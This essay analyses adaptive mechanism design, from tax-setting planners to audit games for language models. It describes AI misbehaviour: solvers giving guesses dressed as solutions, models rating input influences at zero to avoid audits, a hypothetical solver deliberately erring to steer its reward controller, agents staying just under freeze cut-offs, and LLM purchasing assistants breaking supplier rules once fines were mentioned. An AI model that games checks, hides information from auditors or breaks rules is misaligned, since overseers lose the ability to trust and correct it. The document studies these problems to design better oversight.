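A proof can leave out other things besides agents who plan ahead, as engineers learned from adaptive controllers, which tune their own settings while they steer a machine. By the end of the 1970s, several such controllers had proofs of stability. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that small omissions from the model could make them fail.

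The proofs assumed that the designer knew a basic feature of the machine, which in effect limited how far its response could lag behind the controller's signals. In the counterexample, the designer models the machine as a simple system that responds gradually. The real machine also has a component whose effects die out about fifteen times faster. A controller with well-chosen constant settings would have worked even though the model omitted this component.

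The adaptive controller failed when the command signal contained a particular fast oscillation. The extra lag made its corrections increase the error instead of reducing it, and the controller kept raising its own settings until the system became unstable. A slower oscillation of similar size caused no trouble.

Any persistent disturbance, even a constant one, could cause the second failure. The controller adjusted its settings by adding up the product of the remaining error and a measured signal over time. The disturbance affected both, so the product didn't average out to zero and the sum kept growing. In one simulation, the output seemed to have settled while a setting drifted steadily towards the point of instability. With a disturbance one-fifth the size, the failure would still have happened, but it would have taken about 25 times as long.

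*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) calls this drift wind-up, and some tolls would be prone to it too. Suppose a rule raises the toll by 0.1 times the excess of traffic over 50%, and 60% of drivers take the first road whatever the toll. After 100 updates, the toll has risen by an hour. The externality rule would settle at 0.6 hours because each update also discards a tenth of the old toll. Ethereum's base fee and the adaptive lending rates don't discard part of their old value in this way, which is why a brief manipulation could leave them at the wrong level.

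The externality rule can still become unstable when it uses old traffic counts. On the road that takes x⁴ hours, a step of 0.1 works well with current counts, but if the counts are five updates old, the toll overshoots and its swings grow. Slow adjustment does not always help, since Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) discuss a form of instability that arises in slow adaptation when the model leaves out small, fast effects.

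In a commentary published with the counterexample, Karl Johan Åström suggested two fixes, adding small test signals or switching off adaptation when the data aren't informative. Another fix is to keep the settings within fixed bounds, as the token-issuance design does. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that this prevents runaway behaviour for a class of simple systems, including the one in the counterexample, whatever the command signal. For a toll, the bounds would be a published minimum and maximum. These limit the damage from a bad update or a manipulative fleet, but the designer has to derive them from some model of the traffic.

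## Taxes set by formula, by a learned planner and by hand

A road toll can be a single number, but an income tax usually has a separate marginal rate for each range of income, or bracket. The marginal rate is the share of each additional dollar that goes in tax. Economists have derived a formula for the best marginal rates, which provides a benchmark for planners that learn the rates by trial and error.

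### The Saez formula

In *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, Saez (2000) worked out what happens when a government slightly raises the marginal rate in a narrow band of incomes around z and changes nothing else.

Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more tax. The government gains the revenue but also cares about the people who lose it. Let G be the value it places on a dollar held by people who earn more than z, relative to a dollar of revenue. Its net gain is then 1 − G per dollar raised.

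People inside the band keep less of each additional dollar, so they earn less, and the government loses the tax on that income. The elasticity e measures how strongly they respond. It is the percentage by which income falls when the share people keep of an additional dollar falls by 1%. At the best marginal rate T, the gain equals the loss, which gives

T = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here a is z times the density of people earning z, divided by the share of people earning more than z. It is large at incomes where a higher rate would discourage many people and collect from few, so the best rate at those incomes is low.

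Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, apply the formula to top incomes in the United States. Taxpayers above $400,000 earned about $1.2 million on average, which makes a equal to 1.5. An extra dollar matters little to them, so G is close to zero. With a mid-range estimate of 0.25 for e, the best top rate is 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.25), or 73%. The actual top rate, including state taxes, was 42.5%, which would be best only if e were about 0.9.

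The answer therefore depends heavily on e. The formula makes the strong assumptions that changing the rate in one bracket doesn't change what people in other brackets earn, and that e is a stable number that a government can measure. Diamond and Saez point out that e depends partly on how easily people can avoid tax. In 1992, for example, Americans rushed to cash in stock options before the top rate went up in 1993. A government that looked only at income reported in 1993 would have seen a large drop and concluded that high rates discourage work, even though much of the income had only been shifted to 1992.

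### A planner trained with its taxpayers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) let a neural network, the planner, set tax rates in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. The planner chooses a rate for each of seven brackets at the start of a year and divides the revenue equally among the workers at the end. It observes what the workers earn and own but not how skilled they are. Both the planner and the workers learn by reinforcement learning.

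Training the planner and the workers together was unstable, because workers who met high taxes before they had learned to earn could settle on doing nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes, then exposed them to nearly random rates before the planner began optimising. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because its feedback came from workers who hadn't yet learned to respond to taxes. The pricing platform trained by Brero and colleagues also needed its sellers to adapt first.

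In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner learned almost the same rates as the Saez formula. In the trading economy, it did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised average utility weighted towards low earners by 8% and the product of equality and productivity by 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The Saez formula scored lower partly because it leaves out how taxing one worker affects other workers' incomes through trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The prices of both fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay the higher rate.

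The formula in this comparison was already partly tuned. Zheng and colleagues recomputed its rates from the incomes that workers reported in recent runs. They also tried many values for the elasticity and kept the one that produced the highest welfare, about 3. A standard regression on incomes and tax rates gave an elasticity of 0.87. In the American top-rate example, using 3 instead of 0.87 would lower the best rate from 43% to 18%. The learned planner therefore outperformed a better formula than a government with ordinary estimates could have used, but it had also trained for a billion steps in the economy where it was tested.

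### Earning a lot one year and little the next

The simulated workers learned to reduce their taxes by earning unevenly. For example, a worker could earn 200 coins in the first year and nothing in the second, instead of 100 in each.

| Schedule | Tax on 100 coins each year | Tax on 200 coins, then none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100 coins, 10% above | 100 | 60 |
| 10% on the first 100 coins, 50% above | 20 | 60 |

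The learned schedule had its highest marginal rates between 39 and 160 coins and much lower ones between 160 and 510. Because the rate fell above 160 coins, high earners could save tax by concentrating their income in some of the years. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US schedule, whose rates only rise with income.

This loophole is easy to close analytically. If marginal rates never fall with income and the schedule stays the same from year to year, no pattern of earnings can produce a lower total tax than earning the same amount each year. The planner was free to choose falling rates and still collected the most revenue after the workers' gaming, so banning falling rates might have lost more revenue than it saved. Rising rates also don't stop people from moving income ahead of a change in the schedule, as happened with stock options in 1992.

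A worker might also have gained by earning less to get a better tax schedule later. There were only four workers, the planner received each one's income before setting the next rates, and workers valued a reward one tax year away at 82% of an immediate one. Zheng and colleagues measured gaming by comparing the tax paid with the tax on the same income spread evenly, which doesn't show whether any worker earned less for this reason.

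They argue that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. But the workers can adapt only in ways the simulation allows, and they cannot, for instance, hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that the ranking of the schedules depends on how we measure welfare.

In *The AI Economist* (2020), the project's first preprint, a learned policy improved the balance of equality and productivity by 16% over the baselines with simulated workers. With human participants recruited online, it achieved a balance only similar to the Saez formula's, although welfare weighted towards low earners was higher. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* later used the same simulated economy with workers that kept learning, but compared its planner with two other learned planners and not with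 a formula.

### An economy of language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural networks with language models. One hundred workers and a planner ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US income data and a written persona, such as a teacher who supports higher taxes on the wealthy or an entrepreneur who resents them. At every step, each worker chose how many hours to work, and its income was its hours times its skill.

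Once per tax year, the planner could move each marginal rate by up to 20 percentage points. It aimed to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income. The researchers put earlier results into the prompts, including the best tax schedule found so far, and left the models' weights unchanged. They also told the planner when to experiment and when to stay with a good schedule. Without the instruction to stay with a good schedule, welfare fell from 84.9% of the estimated optimum to 63.0%.

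Longer tax years went with better results.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps in the run | Approximate number of tax years | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Karten and colleagues conclude that the planner must wait for workers to adapt, as two-timescale theory suggests. The table alone doesn't prove this, because the runs with longer years were also longer overall. With 8-step years, the planner had about as many chances to revise its rates as with 64-step years, but the workers had less than a sixth as much total experience. The workers' utility is better evidence. It stopped improving about 120 steps after a change in the rates, so a planner that revises its rates every 8 steps would judge them long before then.

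The results also depended on the model. After 5,000 steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8% of the optimum and GPT-4o reached 98.2%, compared with 90.0% for the small Llama model. All three are much less capable than current models.

### A formula that started from the learned answer

Karten and colleagues then compared the learned schedule with US federal rates and with schedules they label "Saez". With the seven US brackets, the learned schedule produced 93% higher welfare than US rates did, and the Saez-style schedule produced 114% higher welfare. The learned and Saez-style schedules were not independent, so the difference between them is not a clean comparison of learning with derivation.

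With seven brackets, the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity for the formula, so they varied the learned schedule's rates over a grid and kept the combination with the highest welfare. A search that starts from the learned schedule and keeps the best result should do at least as well as that schedule, apart from noise. The extra welfare shows that the planner missed a better schedule nearby, but not how well an economist would have done with the formula alone.

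In a second test, with three brackets and workers whose utility left out the personas' tax preferences, Karten and colleagues did use Saez's equations. But they estimated the elasticities by making small changes to the learned schedule, so the formula again started from the planner's answer. The formula again produced higher welfare than the planner. They write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but neither comparison supports this.

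The two methods look more useful combined in this case. The planner searched widely without a model of the workers, and a local calculation then improved the result. An elasticity measured near a good tax schedule is also more relevant than one measured under very different taxes, because people's responses change with the rates.

The 93% gain over US rates also calls for caution, because Congress did not choose those rates to maximise this measure of welfare. In the seven-bracket test, a worker also lost about half its utility if the language model judged it dissatisfied with its taxes. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding rates that satisfied the personas as the same small model interpreted them.

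### Workers with no reason to plan

In the formal model, each worker maximises its utility over all the tax years. Karten and colleagues simplify this by assuming that one fixed rule for choosing hours is optimal for a worker, because its preferences don't change over time. This holds if the tax schedule is fixed. If the planner revises the rates after seeing what people earn, a worker might gain by working less this year to get a better schedule next year, like a factory manager who avoids beating a target.

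The simulation gives workers little opportunity to do this. They can't save money or store goods, so nothing they earn in one step helps them in the next. The prompts tell a worker whether its last change in hours raised or lowered its utility and which way to move next, which encourages it to improve its current payoff. One worker among a hundred also has little effect on the income figures the planner sees. The workers see some of their history, but the experiments never test whether they could use it to steer the rates.

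In one variant, the workers voted for the planner at the end of each year and so could directly influence future taxes. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won. Waiting longer between tax changes would not have prevented the workers from influencing later tax rates through their votes.

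### Penalties set by hand

A designer can also pick the numbers by hand and test them in a simulation. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes SWARM, software built for this purpose. Its agents propose interactions to one another, and the software uses signs such as task progress and the amount of rework to estimate the probability that each interaction is harmful. The system's toxicity is the average of this probability over all accepted interactions. The designer can tax transactions, audit them at random, and freeze any agent whose own toxicity passes a cut-off.

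The strict settings were a 10% tax, audits of 25% of interactions and a cut-off of 0.35. Welfare was 40% lower than in a baseline without governance (108.5 compared with 181.4), while toxicity was 0.300 in both. But the two scenarios also had different agents and payoffs. The baseline had five agents, and the strict scenario had seven, including one designed to do harm. Harmful interactions also did more damage in the strict scenario.

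A fairer comparison keeps the agents the same and changes one setting at a time, which Aiersilan and Savitt also did.

| Settings | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All strict | 108.5 | 0.300 |
| Strict, but no transaction tax | 136.2 | 0.294 |
| Strict, but no audits | 111.9 | 0.299 |
| Strict, but cut-off raised to 0.80 | 147.0 | 0.327 |
| Strict, but cut-off lowered to 0.20 | 38.2 | 0.335 |

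The tax and the audits reduced welfare without making the system safer. The cut-off of 0.35 made it safer, lowering toxicity by 8% compared with a cut-off of 0.80, but reduced welfare by about a quarter. Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 raised toxicity and reduced welfare further. Honest agents in SWARM typically have a toxicity of about 0.26, so a cut-off of 0.20 probably freezes them too.

We can't tell from these results whether taxes and audits deter bad behaviour, because the agents follow scripts that mostly don't respond to either, even when an audit takes an agent's money.

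### Charging for harm when nobody responds

The scripts matter even more in a test that charges agents for the harm they cause. A parameter sets the share of an interaction's expected harm that each of its two participants pays. As the parameter rose from 0 to 1, welfare fell from 262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.315.

Most of this apparent collapse is an accounting effect. The welfare figure is the sum of the agents' payoffs. At a setting of 0, nobody pays for the harm, so the sum leaves it out. At 1, both participants pay for all of it, so the sum counts it twice. At 0.5, their payments add up to exactly the harm done, and welfare is 97. If we count the harm once and treat the charges as transfers, welfare is about 97 at every setting, because the agents behave the same way in every run.

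The result is therefore weak evidence against charging for harm. Congestion tolls improve traffic because drivers change roads. If they never did, a toll would also collect money without shortening any trip. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare was 137% higher than with a fixed threshold.

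### Agents that stay just inside the limit

Two of SWARM's scripts react to the rules. After being frozen, an "adaptive adversarial" agent behaves well for a while to repair its score, then returns to causing harm. A "threshold dancer" aims for a score just good enough to avoid the freeze. With a cut-off of 0.35, for example, an agent could keep its toxicity at 0.34 indefinitely without penalty, even though its expected harm would be about 30% higher than a typical honest agent's.

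In a scenario with three threshold dancers among eight agents, toxicity was 0.353, and every run failed the researchers' safety and activity criteria. Welfare was 354.8, higher than in any other scenario, but this total again leaves out harm that nobody pays for. It is unclear how close the dancers came to the cut-off, because it is near 0.35 in the discussion but 0.80 in the table of settings.

Aiersilan and Savitt use this scenario to argue for penalties that grow with the estimated harm. Unlike a cut-off, such a penalty gives an agent at 0.34 a reason to improve. But the agent could still profit by fooling the estimate, and SWARM's "deceptive" agents inflate their scores without doing useful work.

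SWARM also has a scenario called "Adaptive Governance", but its listed rules fix the tax at 5%, the audit rate at 10% and the cut-off at 0.70. Agents' reputations change and the software can freeze agents, but the parameters that determine these penalties stay as the designer set them. The scenario uses milder constants and a different mix of agents.

The project's software page, *SWARM*, reports that tuning the governance settings can delay a collapse but not prevent it once the share of adversarial agents passes a tipping point between 37.5% and 50% of the population. In the paper's test with half the agents adversarial, the safeguards eventually stopped all interaction. An automatic rule that tightened the cut-off whenever toxicity rose might have shut the system down sooner, and threshold dancers could have followed the cut-off to its new level.

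## Audit rates and penalties for AI agents

In SWARM, the designer fixed the audit rate, and the scripted agents mostly ignored it. Audits are harder to design when the auditor is also a learning agent, because it audits only as often as its own rewards make worthwhile. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the program.

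### A game between a solver and an auditor

The paper starts with a simpler game in which the solver chooses between an aligned answer and a misaligned one, such as a guess presented as a solution. The solver gets an extra gain, say 0.5, from misaligned answers, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that merely look right. It also receives 1 for an aligned answer or any unaudited answer, and −1 if an audit shows its answer to be misaligned. The auditor earns 1 for each misaligned answer it catches, loses 0.2 for every audit, and loses another 0.6 if the audited answer was aligned.

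An aligned answer always earns the solver 1. A misaligned answer earns 1.5 without an audit and −0.5 with one, which averages 1.5 − 2q if the auditor checks a share q of the answers. Both kinds of answer earn the same on average when q is 25%. If a share p of the answers is aligned, an audit earns the auditor an average of (1 − p) − 0.6p − 0.2, or 0.8 − 1.6p, which is zero when p is 50%.

The game has no equilibrium in which either model always does the same thing. If every answer were aligned, the auditor would stop auditing, and the solver would then do better with misaligned answers, which would make audits worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with 50% of answers aligned and 25% audited. In general,

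share of aligned answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward if aligned − reward if caught).

The solver's behaviour therefore depends only on the auditor's rewards, and vice versa. The table shows what happens if the designer changes one reward at a time.

| Change | Aligned answers | Audited answers | Misaligned answers that nobody catches, as a share of all answers |
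|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Solver's reward if caught falls from −1 to −3 | 50% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Auditor's catch reward rises from 1 to 2 | 69% | 25% | 23.1% |
| Auditor's false-alarm penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | 67% | 25% | 25.0% |

The harsher penalty halves the audit rate and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, so more misaligned answers go undetected. The designer has to change the auditor's rewards to get better answers.

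The formulas assume that an audit always reaches the right verdict. If the judge condemns 80% of misaligned answers but also 20% of aligned ones, the auditor must check 42% of answers to deter the solver, instead of 25%. Judging errors also create a new equilibrium. If the catch reward exceeds 3.4 in this example, the auditor gains from auditing even when every answer is aligned, because it collects the reward for false convictions. The solver then always behaves well, but the designer pays for an audit of every answer.

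### The paradox of penalties

In the inspection game, the equilibrium crime rate doesn't depend on the size of the punishment. Economists and political scientists have known this result for decades as the paradox of penalties. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive it in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* for citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may look for one. The equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch.

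The evidence from people is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

Learning agents may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the share of aligned answers in the example rises to 60%. Audits then lose money, so the auditor cuts back. Once it checks fewer than 25% of answers, misaligned answers have the higher payoff and become more common, until audits are profitable again. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that crime and inspection keep cycling around the equilibrium in very large populations whose members copy successful strategies.

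In small populations the cycling eventually stops, because one of the strategies dies out by chance and nobody is left to copy it. Severe penalties then do reduce crime, because they make crime more likely to be the strategy that disappears. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also work well, but moderate ones are the riskiest.

When there are very few inspectors, the result depends on how common crime is at the start, not on the size of the penalty. If crime is rare, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so every inspector stops before crime rises. No inspectors are then left for others to imitate, and everyone becomes a criminal. Something similar happened to one of the auditors that Agarwal and colleagues trained.

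### Switching among eight reward profiles

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the instability that the designer should keep changing the rewards. They most want aligned answers with no audits, but no choice of rewards makes this an equilibrium while the solver gains from misbehaving. But language models change their behaviour gradually during training, so a controller that adjusts the rewards in time might keep the pair close to that outcome.

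Their controller is a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options works best by trying them. It chooses among eight reward profiles that the researchers wrote by hand, a default and seven variations. One variation, for example, rewards the solver more for abstaining, and another penalises undetected errors. After each round of training, the controller measures how well the two models do on problems kept out of training and updates its average for the profile it used. Older results lose 10% of their weight each round. The controller then draws a random score near each profile's average, with more randomness for profiles it has tried less, and uses the profile with the highest score.

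The success measure assigns 1 to a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to a wrong program that it catches, 0.1 to an abstention, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to an undetected error.

Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the code, then either wrote one test that it predicted the code would fail or abstained. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to check whether the code was correct. Training lasted 80 outer rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver followed by 75 for the auditor. The researchers ran each method once, with one random seed.

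The rewards stayed constant within each round so that the models could adapt to them. In a separate comparison with about the same total amount of training, results were best with 40 long rounds, worse with 80, and worst with 160 short ones. These were also single runs, but they are consistent with the work of Brero and colleagues and of Karten and colleagues, whose planners also had to wait for agents to adapt.

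### Fewer wrong answers, mostly through abstention

The controller cut the share of samples that the solver answered incorrectly from 0.619 to 0.286. This share ended at 0.608 and 0.598 under the two fixed reward profiles, and at 0.622 for a solver trained without an auditor.

The improvement came mainly from the solver learning when to abstain. When the researchers forced the final model to attempt every validation problem, it failed on 58% of them, not much better than before training. It failed on 86% of the problems where it would have abstained, so it was good at recognising the ones it couldn't solve. This skill is useful, but it differs from the choice in the simple game, where the solver could have given an aligned answer but did not. A small model gets many problems wrong because it lacks the ability to solve them, and mechanisms for agents of unknown ability address this difficulty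 directly.

On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contests, the tuned model gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the model trained with fixed binary rewards. But it also abstained more and solved fewer problems, and it scored lower on the overall measure of success than both the binary-reward model and the original model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems, for which the tuned model had learned the wrong balance between attempting and abstaining.

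The scoring contributes to this result, because the designer scores 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for abstaining. Once the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, the designer scores more from a wrong program than from an abstention. The researchers describe abstaining as preferable to an incorrect attempt, but under their scoring this is true only below that rate.

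A solver can also easily keep its rate of wrong answers low without being useful, by rarely answering. In another run without an auditor, the solver received a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of samples, answered 1% incorrectly, and solved only 1.5%.

### What the fixed rewards left out

The experiment compares tuned rewards with two fixed reward profiles. The researchers chose both profiles by hand instead of deriving them from the equilibrium formulas, so the results give little evidence of how properly derived fixed rewards would have performed.

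Both fixed profiles gave the solver little reason to abstain. Under the binary profile, it earned 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else, so a wrong program scored the same as abstaining. Under the default profile, it lost 1 if the auditor caught an error but earned 0.1 for either abstaining or an undetected error. Abstaining was therefore worthwhile only while the auditor was active.

By round 46 of the default run, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the default rewards gave it too little reason to inspect once correct programs became common, as in the simple game.

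A designer could have predicted this problem from the reward table. The default auditor earns 1 for a catch, but loses 1 for a false alarm, 0.15 for a test that misses a bug, and 2 for an invalid test. Abstaining earns 0 on a faulty program and 0.05 on a correct one. Suppose 60% of the programs are faulty, 5% of the auditor's tests are invalid, and the valid tests expose 30% of the faulty programs and raise false alarms on 20% of the correct ones. Writing tests then loses about 0.065 per program on average, while abstaining earns 0.02.

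One of the seven variations avoids both weaknesses. It penalizes the solver 0.55 for an undetected error and the auditor 0.35 for abstaining on a faulty program. Even with no auditor, a solver under this profile should abstain whenever its chance of success is below about 42%. This profile would have made a stronger fixed baseline than the default, though training might not have produced the calculated behavior. The solver that received 0.1 for abstaining should have attempted every problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving, but it attempted almost none.

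It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it used every profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values differed by less than 0.02, so it evidently didn't identify a best profile. The benefit could have come from responding to the models' progress, from varying the profiles, or from the average reward over the whole run.

A commenter in an online discussion of the paper raised this last possibility and asked for a comparison with the weighted average of the profiles. One of the paper's authors called the comparison a good suggestion but doubted that it would change the results. The author added that a good result for the average would still support the method, because finding the average requires running the bandit algorithm.

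The published figures weaken that reply. Weighted by how often the controller used each profile, the solver's average reward was about 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for an undetected error, whereas the default profile gave 0.1 for each. On average, the tuned solver therefore had a reason to abstain that the default solver lacked. Because the controller used the eight profiles almost equally often, a designer could have calculated nearly the same averages from the list of profiles before any training. The comparison the commenter asked for would show whether adaptation was needed.

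The same commenter proposed testing the instability argument directly by taking a pair of models that perform well, freezing the rewards, and continuing training to see whether performance collapses. The default run is only partial evidence because it never reached a good outcome, so it could not show a collapse from one.

The commenter's broadest objection was that the method relies on a trustworthy way to check answers. With such a check, ordinary training can already aim for good results, and the harder problem is to get good behaviour where nobody can check. The author replied that the paper doesn't claim to replace other methods, and that it adds a training signal, drawn from the interaction between agents, that earlier work hadn't used. This is a fair defence of the method's novelty, but it doesn't answer the objection, because programs are unusually easy to check and the controller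 needed those checks to measure success after every round.

The experiments also do not show how tuning would fare against agents that plan ahead. Each training step raised a model's reward under the current profile, and nothing in the training encouraged the model to influence which profile came next. A patient solver might deliberately make undetected errors under a strict profile so that the controller rates that profile poorly and moves to a more lenient one. Because the controller discards 10% of its old evidence each round, the solver would have to repeat this behavior, but each repetition would need to last only one round.

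### Committing to an audit rate

The penalty paradox disappears if the designer can commit to an audit rate. In the solver-auditor example, a guaranteed rate of 26% would make an aligned answer the solver's best choice every time, compared with half the time when the auditor decides whether to audit. A harsher penalty then saves money because it lowers the rate the designer must guarantee, to 13% with a caught reward of −3.

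Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out the best audit rates for a designer to commit to when a large population of agents applies for benefits, loans or tax relief. Each agent belongs to one of several categories and may claim to be in another. The designer announces an audit rate for each claimed category. If those rates allow several equilibria among the agents, the designer plans for the worst one.

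In the main example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment receives 2 but loses 4 if audited. At an audit rate of p, lying yields 2 − 4p on average and honesty yields 1. Every applicant entitled to 1 therefore lies when the audit rate is below 1/4, and none do when it is above.

Each audit reduces the designer's payoff by 1. An honest low applicant is worth 3 to the designer before payment, an honest high applicant 4, and a liar 0. The designer's average payoff per applicant is p if the low applicants lie and (4 − p)/2 if everyone is honest.

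| Audit rate for high claims | What low applicants do | Designer's payoff per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | Lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | Either, so the designer assumes the worst | 0.25 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 30% | Tell the truth | 1.85 |
| 50% | Tell the truth | 1.75 |

The designer's payoff approaches 15/8, or 1.875, as the audit rate falls towards 25%, but drops to 0.25 at 25% itself. There is therefore no best rate, because any rate above 25% can be improved on by a slightly lower one that is still above 25%. In practice, the designer should leave a comfortable margin above 25%. If some liars win their appeals and the expected penalty is 3.5 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 28.6%. A rate of 26% then fails completely, while a rate of 30% still works and lowers the designer's payoff by only about 1%.

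A simple tuning rule that lowers the audit rate as long as audits find no lies can cross this kind of threshold without warning, because reports look equally honest at audit rates of 50% and 26%.

The example also shows why the designer must commit to audits in advance. Once everyone is honest, each audit costs 1 and catches nobody, so a designer who could reconsider would cancel them. The auditor in the default run stopped checking for a similar reason.

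For more than two categories, Das and colleagues prove that all agents below some level exaggerate and those above it are honest. Their algorithm compares only a short list of candidate policies, whose length grows with the square of the number of categories. The policy it selects doesn't always eliminate lying, because if most applicants belong to the highest category, paying the few liars can be cheaper than auditing everyone who claims to be in it.

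A larger penalty provably never hurts a committed designer. If the penalty doubles, the designer can halve the audit rate without changing the agents' incentives, and so spend less on audits.

### What "adaptive" means in the audit model

Das and colleagues call an audit policy adaptive if its audit rates depend on how many agents claim each category. For example, the designer might audit 26% of high claims if exactly half the applicants make them, and audit everyone otherwise. This is the published-formula kind of adaptation, because the designer announces the whole formula in advance and learns nothing from earlier rounds.

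A formula that adjusts audit rates to the overall proportions of claims in each category does no better than constant rates, provided that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments from one category to the next. An agent cares only about the audit rate it faces, and no single agent is large enough to change the overall proportions. Any behaviour that a formula can produce is therefore also possible under some constant rates. The result doesn't extend to a large operator that files thousands of claims, because it could shift the proportions.

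The paper also has a tuning rule for a designer that doesn't know how common each category is. A bandit algorithm chooses from a list of the candidate policies, which has at most 200 entries for ten categories. Agarwal and colleagues also have a bandit choose from a list, but they wrote theirs by hand. Das and colleagues prove that their own list always contains a policy close to the best, and that regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. Their theorem assumes that the designer knows the payments and penalties and that agents respond only to the current round's rates, so it doesn't cover a population that lies for a while to change later rates.

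### Random review as a minimum audit rate

Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to build some commitment into their system. The auditor screens every answer, and a more expensive judge reviews whatever it flags. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, and neither the solver nor the auditor knows in advance which ones. This random review exposes solver errors that an auditor could otherwise hide by never flagging anything, and the designer can penalise the auditor for them.

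The random reviews alone may not deter the solver. If it gains 0.5 from misbehaving and the review rate is 10%, the reward for an aligned answer must exceed the reward for a caught one by more than 5, so the solver's reward if caught would have to be below −4. The researchers have not tested this protocol.

Random audits also fix a different weakness, which arises when an agent's own report determines whether anyone checks it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a rating, the auditor changes that part of the input several times and records the share of changes that alter the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and this share.

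Concentrating checks on the parts that the model rates as important saves resources, but it gives the model a reason to rate every part at zero. Suppose a part's true influence is 0.5 and the auditor changes it three times. The measured share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest rating loses 0.083 on average each time the auditor checks it. A model that rates every part at zero avoids all checks and loses nothing. A bonus for each rating that the auditor checks instead leads the model to exaggerate the influence of parts that had none.

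The fix is to make some checks at random, regardless of the ratings. If every part has an influence of 0.5, a model that rates them all at zero loses 0.333 on average per random check. Honest ratings then do better than all zeros when more than a quarter of the checks are random. Making twelve changes per check reduces the noise in the measurements, so only about 8% of checks need to be random. The share needed therefore depends on how accurate the checks are, although Zhang and colleagues call it a small floor.

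Five commercial language models made a one-time choice between hiding the influences and reporting them honestly, with the payoffs spelled out. The models almost always switched to whichever option the audit rule favoured.

### Fines that lower compliance

Other models don't respond to penalties as the formulas assume. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

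When the rule was plainly worded and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. This could only make violations less profitable, but compliance fell in seven models and rose in none. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. They compare this with a study in which parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine for lateness, because they treated the fine as a price.

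The derived audit rate can be a reasonable guide for a model that breaks the rule whenever the saving exceeds the expected fine. Such a model would risk a $2,400 fine to save $2,400 at any audit rate below 100%, and raising the fine to $9,600 would lower that threshold to 25%. Announcing the fine gains nothing, and may do harm, if the model would follow the rule anyway. Five of the models complied every time with the small fine in place, although the expected cost of breaking the rule was far below the saving.

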